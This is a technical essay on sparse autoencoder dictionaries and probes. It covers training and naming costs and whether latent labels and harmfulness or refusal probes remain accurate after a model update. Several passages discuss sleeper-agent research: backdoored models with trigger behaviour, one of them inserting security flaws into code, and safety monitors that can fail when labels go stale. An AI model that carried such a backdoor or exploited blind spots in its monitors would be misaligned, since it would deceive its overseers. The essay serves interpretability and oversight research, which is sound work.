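Six FLOPs per parameter is a slight overestimate. The totals published by Ghilardi and colleagues imply five, presumably because training doesn't need a gradient for the encoder's input. Using five would lower the Mistral estimate by 8%.

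The GPU time is much less certain. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method that also selects which layer to read, took 7.91 hours on one A800 GPU to process 100 million tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model. That is about 3,500 tokens per second, whereas the estimate uses 9,000 for a model seven times larger. The method needs an extra backward pass through the language model, but the gap suggests that ordinary research code runs well below 40% of peak. At that efficiency, training the Mistral dictionary from scratch might cost a few hundred dollars. Careful engineering can make training much faster. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch for a dictionary of this width in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, reading the activations from disk. At 4,096 activations per batch, 800 million activations would take about two and a half hours.

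Storing the activations saves money when several dictionaries share a layer, because running the model takes just over half of the FLOPs. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The activations for a 5-million-token fine-tune would fit on a laptop.

The 160-fold ratio also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries for diffusion language models on 150 million tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) used 500 million for Qwen3-8B, and Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion for dictionaries as wide as Mistral's. Five million tokens would be 30, 100 and 1,600 times fewer, respectively. But only the 800-million-token dictionary has been compared with a fine-tuned one on the same model, and there is no evidence that 5 million tokens could match 8 billion.

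Token counts also don't reliably indicate how much training a dictionary has had. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained on a billion tokens in 31,250 steps, while *Size Doesn't Matter* took 244,140 steps over half as many tokens. The Mistral experiment didn't include a from-scratch run with small batches, which might also have needed far fewer than 800 million tokens. Some of the apparent saving from the warm start may therefore come from the smaller batch.

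### Naming costs more than fine-tuning

The other half of the compute estimate is based on the naming pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. Their explaining model, Llama 3.1 70B, is given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent, so t is 1,280 tokens plus the length of the instructions. A model of that size uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Naming 131,000 latents therefore takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, twice as many as training the dictionary from scratch and 350 times as many as fine-tuning it. Finding the excerpts requires running the model and dictionary over 10 million tokens, which alone takes slightly more compute than the whole fine-tune.

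Published prices vary more than these FLOP counts. The table scales the prices to 131,000 latents. The scoring prices are for a method called detection, which here tests each description on 100 excerpts.

| Job | Language model | Source of the price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Llama 3.1 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $26 |
| Naming | Llama 3.1 | EleutherAI | $114 |
| Naming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EleutherAI | $740 |
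| Scoring | Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $770 |
| Scoring | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paulo and colleagues | $7,200 |

EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that naming 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues' figure of $200 per million latents looks low even by their own numbers. Their scoring prices work out to about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama. At that rate, the excerpts alone would cost $57 for the Mistral dictionary. A more expensive explaining model doesn't seem to help much, because Claude's descriptions didn't score much higher than Llama's.

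These prices are from 2024, and someone naming latents now would use a different model at a different price. Comparing FLOPs avoids that problem and gives a rough rule. With a 70-billion-parameter explaining model, naming the Mistral dictionary takes more compute than training it from scratch on fewer than about 1.75 billion tokens. With an 800-million-token training run, naming takes more compute if the explaining model has more than about 32 billion parameters. If someone also scores every name on 100 excerpts, training would have to exceed 25 billion tokens to take more compute than naming and scoring. In dollars, training from scratch costs more than naming at the lowest naming price or with inefficient training code.

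At any plausible price, renaming every latent costs more than fine-tuning the dictionary. Fine-tuning costs about 50 cents, and new names cost $26 to $740. Fine-tuning saves perhaps $50 on training, and in most of these cases keeping the old names saves more than that. Users therefore have a financial reason to assume, without checking, that the old names still apply.

Checking every old name thoroughly costs more than writing new ones. Detection uses about 17,000 input tokens per latent, 13 times as many as the excerpts used for naming contain. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, testing the whole file would cost $770, while replacing it would cost $26. About 70% of the detection tokens are reusable, so a language model service that stores repeated parts of the prompt could lower the cost of testing. Using fewer excerpts lowers that cost in proportion, and testing only a sample of latents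 lowers it much further. Paulo and colleagues also describe a cheaper score that compares numerical summaries of the description and the excerpts. It would cost about $66 for this dictionary, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection.

These sums are small for one dictionary. A developer who can afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model can afford $770, so cost is a weak reason to leave the dictionary's names untested. Cost matters more with many dictionaries. Ghilardi and colleagues had descriptions written and scored for only 64 latents per dictionary, mainly, they say, because of the cost of annotation.

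If people corrected the old names by hand or built alerts on particular latents, they would also have to redo that work after the latents are renamed. Reviewing 131,000 latents by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours.

### For probes, the labels are the cost

Running 450 prompts of 50 tokens each through half of Mistral-7B takes about a second on the GPU assumed above, and fitting a probe with 4,097 parameters takes even less compute. Re-fitting therefore saves almost no compute, and any saving comes from needing fewer labels.

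If a person needs one minute per label and earns $30 an hour, each label costs 50 cents. Labelling 450 examples would then cost $225, more than four times the estimated price of training the Mistral dictionary from scratch. Re-fitting with 50 labels would cost $25 and save $200. The saving is larger when labelling requires an expert. A doctor who spends five minutes on each answer at $150 an hour costs $12.50 per label, so using 50 labels instead of 450 would save $5,000.

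Language models can label much more cheaply. At the scoring prices Paulo and colleagues report, judging a 32-token excerpt costs about 0.006 cents with Llama and 0.055 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 2,000-token conversation would cost about 0.6 cents at the same Claude price, so 450 of them would cost less than $3. If a language model can label the property reliably, reducing the number of labels saves almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on paying a person to check some of the model's answers.

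The saving from few-label methods also disappears when the probe's owner can reuse the old labelled prompts. These methods save the most money when only an expert can judge the updated model's output, for example when checking whether a medical answer is correct.

Testing a probe can cost more than re-fitting it. By the previous section's estimate, detecting a drop in AUC from 0.93 to 0.90 takes about 320 labels. At 50 cents each, those labels cost $160, while the 50 labels for the re-fit cost $25. As with dictionaries, a budget that covers only the repair is too low, because it leaves out the testing needed to trust the result.

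### Whole suites and grouped layers

Training dictionaries for every layer takes substantial compute and storage. Lieberum and colleagues used the equivalent of more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute for the first Gemma Scope, which has more than 400 dictionaries in its main release and over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Both figures correspond to roughly 6 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 6,000 times the estimate for training the Mistral dictionary from scratch.

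The main release has about 30 million latents, and naming them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than a tenth of the compute used for training. This is partly because the training runs were long, at 4 to 16 billion tokens, and partly because so many extra versions were trained. But scoring every name on 100 excerpts would take slightly more compute than all the training.

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Training the chat versions from scratch on as many tokens as the originals would have roughly doubled the training compute, so McDougall and colleagues saved a great deal by using a warm start. They also warm-started dictionaries that span several layers from single-layer ones. A straightforward implementation of these multi-layer dictionaries needs compute proportional to the square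 of the number of layers, so shortening their training saves more than it would for single-layer ones.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains 544 dictionaries with about 37 million latents in total, covering every layer of seven models. Six of the models are base models, so anyone who works with their chat versions may need to adapt the dictionaries. Relabelling all 37 million latents would cost about $7,400 at Paulo and colleagues' price and $32,000 at EleutherAI's price for Llama.

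Training fewer dictionaries is another way to save. The Group-SAE method of Ghilardi and colleagues measures the average angle between different layers' activations for the same tokens, groups neighbouring layers that are similar, and trains one dictionary per group. Each training activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. If A is the cost of running the model, T the cost of training one dictionary, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the fraction saved is

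1 − (A + G·T) / (A + L·T)

The model has to run only once either way, so grouping doesn't reduce A. Ghilardi and colleagues chose the smallest number of groups that kept the largest angle within a group, averaged over the groups, below a fixed limit. They trained every dictionary on a billion tokens and obtained these savings:

| Model | Layers | Groups | FLOPs, one dictionary per layer | FLOPs, one per group | Saving |
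|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

Grouping raised the FVU by about 0.015 and increased the damage to next-token loss by about 0.6% of the intact model's loss. At equal compute, grouped dictionaries had a lower FVU and did less damage to the loss than smaller dictionaries trained separately for every layer. The descriptions for grouped dictionaries scored about as well as those for ordinary ones. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, so the right number of groups for a model like Mistral-7B is unknown.

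Grouping reduces naming costs more than training costs. Pythia 1B needs six dictionaries instead of 16, so there are 62.5% fewer latents to name. This matters most when grouping is combined with fine-tuning. If Mistral-7B had a dictionary of 131,000 latents for each of its 32 layers, fine-tuning all of them on 5 million tokens would cost about $10. Halving the number of dictionaries would save only about $5 on fine-tuning, but it would leave 2.1 million fewer latents to name, saving between $420 and $1,800 on naming with Llama. It would also halve the work of checking old names. An update could make neighbouring layers less similar, so anyone reusing the old groups would first need to measure the angles again.

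### When the saving is too small to matter

For a single dictionary of Mistral's size, the shortcut saves about $50 in GPU time, or a few hundred dollars with slow code. If a researcher needs a day to get the warm start working, that day probably costs more than the shortcut saves. The better reason to fine-tune a single dictionary is index alignment, which training from scratch would not provide. The 30–50% saving that Chen and colleagues found when transferring a dictionary to a wider model would be worth only $15 to $25 on a $50 run, before counting the time spent fitting the maps between the models. If someone has already published dictionaries for the successor, as Google has for the Gemma 3 chat models, there is no training cost to save.

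A developer who updates Mistral-7B every week and wants dictionaries for all 32 layers would pay about $830 per update, or $43,000 a year, to train them from scratch. Fine-tuning would cost about $500 a year. Renaming all 4.2 million latents each week at EleutherAI's price for Llama would add $190,000 a year, so a developer on a budget would almost certainly reuse most of the old names.

Fine-tuning also saves more when the training text must be the chat model's own replies, because the model has to generate them first. At 500 tokens per reply, 5 million tokens is 10,000 replies, which a small team could generate in an afternoon. Training on 800 million tokens would take 1.6 million replies, more than the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two sources of prompts for Gemma Scope 2.

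## Whether old labels still hold after adaptation

An old label can become false because the model update changed which activation a text produces, even if the latent's own weights stay the same. It can also become false because fine-tuning the dictionary changed which activations make the latent fire. Sometimes the two changes cancel out. If the update rotates every activation and fine-tuning rotates every latent in the same way, all the dictionary's directions change but every label is still true. Judging a label therefore requires first deciding what makes two latents the same.

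### Direction, firing pattern and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures of similarity between latents. Let d_j be the decoder direction of latent j, scaled to length one, and let f_j(x) be its value on activation x. Write g for the rest of the model, which turns an activation into next-token scores. Removing the latent's contribution changes those scores by

e_j(x) = g(x − f_j(x)·d_j) − g(x)

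With E for an average over a sample of text, the similarities of latents j and k are

direction: d_j · d_k

firing pattern: E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] · E[f_k²])

effect: E[e_j · e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² · E‖e_k‖²)

All three similarities are cosines, so their maximum is 1. Similarity of firing pattern is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents whose values are always proportional. Similarity of direction is the easiest to compute because it needs no text, but a label written from excerpts, such as "contracts", describes the firing pattern, and a label such as "makes the model refuse" describes the effect.

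Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that direction and firing pattern can vary independently. In one, every activation is zu, a positive amount z of a single direction u. One latent has the value z when z is at most 2, another has the value z when z is above 2, and each is silent otherwise. Each latent adds its value times u to the reconstruction. Exactly one of them fires on any activation, so the reconstruction is always perfect. The two latents have a direction similarity of 1 and a firing-pattern similarity of 0.

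In the other construction, every activation is z(u + v), where u and v are orthogonal. Two latents both have the value z, and one adds u while the other adds v. The reconstruction is again perfect, but now the latents always fire together even though their directions are orthogonal.

The construction with a single direction is a little artificial, since an ordinary encoder row can't produce a value that grows with z up to 2 and then drops to zero. With a second dimension, ordinary encoder rows are enough. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures how legal a text is and the second measures whether somebody is asking a question. A contract produces (2, 0) and a legal question produces (2, 2). A JumpReLU dictionary has three latents, each with a cut-off of 1 and no offset:

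| Latent and label | Encoder row | Direction | Value on the contract | Value on the legal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "contracts" | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B, "legal questions" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| C, "questions" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

This dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly. If training exchanged the encoder rows of A and B, the reconstructions, the L0 and all three directions would stay the same, but latent A, still labeled "contracts", would fire only on legal questions. Gradient descent is unlikely to make a full exchange, but a partial one would be enough to make both labels misleading.

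The effect on the output can differ again. If the later layers respond linearly to small changes in the activation, through a matrix J, then Suvorikova and colleagues show that

similarity of effect = similarity of firing pattern × cosine between J·d_j and J·d_k

Latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have very similar effects by this measure. But latents that fire together and have almost identical directions can have opposite effects. For example, two directions might share a large component u and differ only in a small component at right angles to it, +0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If u has no effect on the later layers, only the small components matter, and removing one latent has the opposite effect of removing the other.

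These definitions compare two dictionaries for the same model, so they need care when applied across an update. Firing patterns can still be compared by running the same text through both versions and comparing the old latent's values with the new one's. Similarity of direction assumes that a direction means the same thing in both versions, which would be false if the update rotated the activations. Similarity of effect requires a separate g for each version. An update that changes only the later layers would leave a latent's direction and firing pattern alone, but removing the latent could now change the output differently, so a label like "makes the model refuse" could become false.

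A latent's firing pattern can also score as highly similar after the text it covers has changed. In an idealised case that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, a specific latent takes over part of the text that a general latent used to cover. If the general latent loses a share φ of its squared activity, the similarity between its old and new firing patterns is √(1 − φ). A "legal text" latent that loses 30% of its squared activity to a new latent for contracts still scores 0.84. Its label would now be wrong about contracts, which might be the texts somebody wanted to find.

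Two latents can match only partly. In a very small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found that two separately trained dictionaries each had a latent that responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". Their method, which matches shares of activity instead of whole latents, assigned 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second latent's activity.

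### When only the model changes

Galichin and colleagues measured how well a fixed dictionary reconstructs activations after the model is updated. They trained TopK dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. Every dictionary had 65,536 latents, of which 100 fired per token. Moving from web text to chat text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and moving from the base model to its chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen dictionaries got only slightly worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to Qwen's base models having been trained on a large amount of conversation.

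They then ran the same web text through both models of each pair and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens was between 13% and 17%, depending on the layer. For each selected token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. This overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. If 100 latents are active in each model, an overlap of 0.1 means that about 18 are active in both, and 0.5 means that about 67 are.

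Galichin and colleagues interpret this as feature drift, in which fine-tuning makes existing latents fire on different text. They acknowledge that low overlap could also mean that the dictionary represents the changed activations poorly, but reject this explanation because the FVU rose so little. However, the FVU covers all tokens, while the overlap covers only those whose activations changed most, which weakens their argument. On those tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so the dictionary captured some of the change but missed much of it. Some of the newly active latents may simply reflect a poor fit to unfamiliar activations.

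Overlap is also unstable when the model doesn't change. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put adjectives in front of nouns, for example changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel", and compared the latents active on the noun. Across 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives, the noun typically lost 20–60% of its original latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and one might expect the adjective only to add latents. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, and models of up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern.

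If the noun gained as many latents as it lost, those losses would correspond to overlaps between 0.67 and 0.25. Much of the range Galichin and colleagues found lies between these values. The structure of their dictionaries also contributes to low overlap because, as Bolik and colleagues point out, a TopK dictionary can't activate a new latent without switching off an old one.

The comparison is rough because the models and dictionaries differ and Galichin and colleagues kept the text identical. It still suggests that a few extra words can reduce overlap to about 0.4. An overlap of 0.1 is harder to dismiss. Bolik and colleagues also looked at why latents disappeared. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had encoder outputs close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. This suggests that many latents stop firing because their input weakens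 rather than because something suppresses them. An update could presumably switch latents off in the same way.

The refusal experiment in the same work by Galichin and colleagues is easier to relate to labels. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, first with the base model's activations and then with the chat model's. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were on both lists, though that is more than the 0.06 that two random lists of that length would share on average. Someone who had used the base model's list to pick latents for monitoring harmful requests would mostly be watching the wrong ones in the chat model. Interventions on the chat model supported the view that the latents on its own list help control refusal, while those on the base model's list had much less influence.

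The change in weights may not account for all 59 replacements, because the surrounding text also differed. Galichin and colleagues recorded activations at the last position before the response, which was the end of the chat formatting in one model and a plain line break in the other. A latent can also drop out of the top 64 by firing a little less, without its label becoming false. The latents that entered the top 64 are more of a problem. If a latent used to fire on legal warnings and now also fires on harmful instructions, its old description omits an important part of what it does.

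Because the dictionary was the same throughout, every latent kept the same encoder row and direction. Comparing the old and new directions would have given a score of 1 for all 65,536 latents. Fine-tuning the dictionary on the chat model might have made some latents activate on their old text again or moved others further from it, but Galichin and colleagues didn't try this.

### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

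*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a similar contrast after much less training. Its four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B had trained on only 2,000 examples each, or 50 for tool calling. The comparison used 100 held-out examples per task, or 13 for tool calling, and ran them through the model before and after fine-tuning. At layer 22 of 26, with a dictionary of 262,000 latents, the average cosine similarities were:

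| Task | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| logical inference between sentences | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 7, the activations stayed above 0.995 and the latents between 0.874 and 0.949.

The paper treats the high cosine similarity of the activations as evidence that fine-tuning barely changed them. But activations can change a lot and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 if they all share a large common component. For example, suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 5 and a token-specific vector of length 1 orthogonal to it. Two activations whose token-specific vectors are orthogonal to each other then have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or 0.96. A dictionary whose decoder offset is close to the common vector subtracts most of it before computing the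 latents, so the latents would change completely. The paper doesn't report the size of the common component in Gemma, so the activations may have changed more than their cosine similarity suggests.

The starting model, which the paper calls the base model, is actually the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, and the experiments use the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for that same version. A mismatch between base and chat versions therefore can't explain the divergence. The results cover further fine-tuning of a chat model, but not the step from base to chat.

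To find out what fine-tuning affected, the paper looks up the most disturbed latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of latents. A language model then sorts the descriptions into groups such as code, reasoning and safety, with one group for narrow or unrelated topics. Latents in that last group changed in every task, which the paper takes as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs more than it needs to. That may be right, but incomplete descriptions would produce the same result. A latent described as responding to plant names might also have responded to something in arithmetic problems all along. The analysis relies on old labels for latents that clearly behave differently after fine-tuning.

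### When the dictionary changes too

The most direct evidence about adapted dictionaries comes from Gupte and colleagues. They trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous round's model had generated. They trained a control copy of each model on fresh text from the Pile for the same number of steps. After each round, they fine-tuned the original dictionary separately on each copy.

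They then used classification tasks from *SAEBench* to test how useful information was spread across the dictionaries' latents. Some classifiers read every latent, and others read only the best one, two or five. For Pythia, fine-tuning the dictionary removed most of the difference in reconstruction between the two copies of the model, and classifiers that read every latent did about equally well on both. Classifiers that read only a few latents still did worse on the self-trained copy. This gap tended to grow from round to round and was largest for classifiers that read a single latent. The dictionary still contained the information, but it was less concentrated in individual latents.

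The results for Gemma 2 2B were more reassuring. The clearest loss was at the middle layer, and fine-tuning the dictionary repaired most of it. Tests that removed latents and measured the effects gave mixed results in both models. One kind of test still showed some damage after fine-tuning the dictionary, while in another the differences were small or changed sign.

These updates were unusually harmful. By the fifth round, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on real text (higher is worse) was 2.13 times that of its control. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46. Few developers would release a model that had deteriorated this much, so the Pythia results probably overstate the damage from an ordinary update.

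The test could also miss damage. Gupte and colleagues report how much worse the self-trained copy did than the control, so any harm common to both cancels out. The control had gone through ordinary continued training, which is much closer to a normal update than self-training is, and its latents could have changed roles without affecting the comparison. The test also chooses the best latents again for each dictionary. If latent 9,000 began to fire on the text that latent 5,000 used to cover, the score could stay the same even though the labels for both would now be wrong.

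Bricken and colleagues tracked latents by number in their sleeper-agent study, using two training paths that introduced the new model and the new text in opposite orders. Latent 169 rotated in the second step of both paths. They take this pattern as a sign that a latent's new role depends on the combination of the new model and the new text.

Bricken and colleagues checked the method by repeating it with an ordinary pre-trained model that had never learned the sleeper agent's trigger behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the rotated latents as related to that behaviour, compared with 12% in the main experiment and 3% of random latents. The new text alone was enough to give latents new roles. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words from the sleeper agent's repeated phrase, and they had rotated less than those in the main experiment. Strengthening them didn't produce the trigger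 behaviour, while strengthening one of the sleeper agent's latents did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant latents but prone to false positives, and they recommend confirming its results by intervention.

Old labels no longer hold for the latents from the control experiment, even though those latents are false alarms for someone who wants to know what a sleeper agent learned. A latent that has started to fire on one word from the new training text has a new role, even if the model has learned nothing.

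Further experiments used a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents in the smaller model and 8% in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in each model. These percentages may be too low, because Claude received only short fragments and missed at least two latents that seemed relevant. Bricken and colleagues also noticed latents that fired on very similar, unrelated text in both the main experiment and the control. Because all the runs started from the same dictionary, the researchers suspect one of its latents was likely to change under any further training.

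Another group repeated the experiment with TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, using a dictionary that read the residual stream at five points at once. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or the repeated phrase. Under this strict rule, 71% of the active latents that rotated on both paths were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This share is much higher than in the original work, but half of the new training stories contained the trigger, whereas the sleeper agent's text made up only 1% of the original mixture.

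The replication also showed that index alignment can be unreliable, because what a latent does after adaptation can depend on the order in which its dictionary encountered the changes to the model and text. Both paths start from the same dictionary and end with the same model and text, but some latents with the same index fired on different tokens in the two final dictionaries, and some were relevant to the trigger behaviour in only one of them. An old label specific enough to describe one version of such a latent would be wrong about the other.

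### Why many labels may survive

Many labels probably still survive a mild update. The 169 latents that Bricken and colleagues singled out are 0.07% of their dictionary. That figure understates the change, because it leaves out latents that rotated in the first step of a path or in only one of the second steps, and because a latent that turned by 45 degrees still counts as stable. But it suggests that fine-tuning a dictionary on a new model and a small amount of new text doesn't rearrange the whole dictionary.

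Firing patterns can also be stable, as they were between Mistral-7B and its mathematics version. This is more relevant to labels than a comparison of directions, because labels describe when latents fire. Firing patterns changed much more in the Gemma pair from the same course project.

Galichin and colleagues argue that most of a base model's concepts survive fine-tuning. Besides their own reconstruction results, they cite studies that found directions for toxic personas and for backtracking during reasoning in base models, before fine-tuning strengthened them. This evidence supports keeping the old dictionary more than it supports keeping the old labels, because Galichin and colleagues also claim that the surviving latents fire in new contexts. A label that describes when a latent fires can therefore become outdated even if the latent's direction stays the same.

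Low similarity between a latent's old and new directions can also overstate the damage to its label, since the latents that Xu and colleagues tracked kept rotating after their meanings had settled. Adapting an existing autoencoder at least avoids the mismatch caused by training a new one from a different random seed, which occurs even when the model hasn't changed.

The strongest reason for caution is that the failures may not be spread evenly. If 97% of the Mistral dictionary's 131,000 labels remained true after an update, about 3,900 would be false. If these were scattered at random, a monitor based on 20 latents would contain 0.6 false labels on average, which might be tolerable. But a chat model differs from its base mainly in how it responds to requests, and a safety monitor is likely to depend on latents connected with those responses. In the refusal experiment, most of the latents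 that distinguished harmful instructions changed, even though the dictionary as a whole still reconstructed the model fairly well.

Averages can also hide changes in latents that fire rarely or weakly. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and TinyStories-33M, and grouped the latents by their share of squared activity. The most active latents, which together had 50% of the activity, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch between dictionaries, while the least active, with only 10% of the activity, accounted for 28–40%. These comparisons used fixed models, so the pattern may differ when a model's weights are updated. If it is similar, an average weighted by activity would look good mainly because of latents whose labels were unlikely to become wrong anyway.

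Depth probably also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, Gupte and colleagues found that the original dictionary worked nearly as well on the self-trained model as on the control at layer 5, but much worse at layer 19. In the Gemma 3 experiments, latents also tended to change more in later layers. Labels for punctuation or word forms in an early layer therefore seem fairly safe to keep after a mild update, but labels for refusal or persona in a late layer need much more evidence, especially if the update was meant to change that behaviour.

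### Probes that keep their name but read a different cue

Re-fitting a probe creates a similar problem. Someone labels new examples as harmful or harmless and fits the probe to them. The new probe is still called the "harmfulness probe", but it uses whatever best separates the two groups, which may not be what the old probe used.

Suppose harmful intent and alarming vocabulary lie along perpendicular directions in the activations. The harmful and harmless prompts in the old training set used the same alarming words, so the classes differed only in intent. Assume, as before, that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, and that the class averages are two standard deviations apart along the intent direction. The old probe then depends only on intent, and its AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

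After an update, somebody re-fits the probe on recent user requests, in which the harmful ones also tend to contain alarming words. For simplicity, suppose the update left both directions alone. The classes now differ by 2 along each of them, so the best linear probe gives intent and vocabulary equal weight. The two probes would have these AUCs:

| Test prompts | Old probe | Re-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
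| recent requests | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| prompts with matched vocabulary | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Re-fitting the probe clearly improves its results on recent requests but worsens them on prompts with matched vocabulary, such as those in XSTest. The probe keeps its old label even though it now responds to vocabulary as much as to intent.

Keeping the re-fitted weights close to the old ones reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The new examples still determine how the weights change, so if the harmful examples contain more alarming words, the weights shift partly toward detecting those words. Moving only the threshold avoids this because the weights stay the same. Even then, a model update can change what those weights detect, just as it can change when an unaltered latent fires.

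The angle between the old and new weights doesn't show whether the cue has changed. In the example, the weights turned by 45 degrees because the probe started using another cue, but they can turn just as far because the model now represents the original cue in a different direction. If an update only rotates the latents, a re-fitted probe that reads all of them can undo the rotation, as in the linear autoencoder of Gupte and colleagues. Its weights may look completely different, but every score is the same, so the old name is as accurate as before. The same applies to a probe on the raw activations if the update rotates them. However, anyone who had explained the probe by listing the latents with the largest weights would need a new explanation.

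The meaning of the training labels can also change. XSTest's unsafe prompts are ones a model should refuse, while OR-Bench's are ones that moderation judged toxic. A probe fitted on one set and then refitted on the other could keep the same name but learn a different distinction. A high AUC on the new labels would show only that the probe had learned the new distinction.

Some probes predict what the model will do, so the texts they should flag can change when the model is updated. If the updated model refuses more medical questions, a probe labeled "about to refuse" should score those questions higher than before, or its label will no longer be accurate. The same rise would be an error in a probe for harmful intent in the prompt, because the questions haven't become more harmful.

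No published experiment seems to have tested whether re-fitting a probe after a model update changes the cue it detects. The best reason to suspect that it could is that Wang, Wei and colleagues and Laubrock both found probes on unchanged models that separated their original classes well but detected something narrower than their labels described. The same problem could arise during re-fitting, and a small set of new examples is less likely to include the cases that would reveal it.

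## How to check labels after adaptation

Automatic comparisons take little enough compute to run on every latent. Tests that need a language model or a person take more compute or time, so they suit a sample of latents and the few that matter most. For a dictionary, the most efficient order is to correlate each latent's values before and after the update, score its old description, intervene on it, and finally have someone read examples. Probes need different checks because they have training labels to test against.

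### Correlate each latent's values

One way to check the labels is to run the same text through the old and updated models, applying the old dictionary to the old model's activations and the adapted dictionary to the updated model's. Each latent j then has two values per token, and r is the correlation between them across all tokens. Calculating r takes only five running totals per latent, so there is no need to store the values. For the Mistral dictionary and 10 million tokens, this would cost less than a dollar under the earlier hardware assumptions.

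If the correlation r is low, running the old dictionary on the updated model can show why. If r is also low with the old dictionary, the model's activations have changed. If r is low only with the adapted dictionary, fine-tuning the dictionary changed the latent.

The text used to check labels has to contain whatever the latents respond to. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of latents, attributes some poor results to concepts missing from the text, such as newlines that preprocessing had removed. For a chat model, web pages alone are not enough. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that 40% of the latents that seemed specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B fired mainly on the markers that separate turns. A latent that fires only a few times in the sample is best treated as untested.

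*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains separate dictionaries on successive checkpoints and accepts a match between latents when r is at least 0.5. That threshold is lenient for keeping a description. In the idealised case from the previous section, where a latent loses part of its text to another latent, a similarity of 0.5 means it has lost 75% of its squared activity, and 0.9 means it has lost 19%. Requiring 0.9 before keeping a name without further checks seems reasonable, but no experiment has tested this.

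Strong activations dominate the correlation. Suppose a latent has the value 10 on the same ten tokens in both models, and after the update it also has the value 1 on 100 new tokens. In a large sample, r is still about 0.95, even though 100 of the latent's 110 active tokens are new. Counting how many active tokens the two versions share would reveal this change with almost no extra computation.

A high r means only that the old label is about as accurate as it was before adaptation. The label may still be accurate when r is low, since a "legal text" latent might now fire on different legal text. Checking whether a label is accurate requires testing the label itself.

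### Score the old description on new activations

In detection scoring, a language model judge uses a latent's description to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in each excerpt, and its predictions are scored against the dictionary's activations. To test an old label after adaptation, the judge uses the old description, and its predictions are scored against the adapted dictionary's activations on the updated model.

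The choice of excerpts largely determines which errors the test can detect. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating excerpts per latent, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 others. In Karvonen and colleagues' suite, the judge gets ten random excerpts, two of the strongest activations, and two more chosen with probability proportional to activation. If the random excerpts don't activate the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%, so a completely outdated description could still score well. It is safer to report both the share of activating excerpts that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects.

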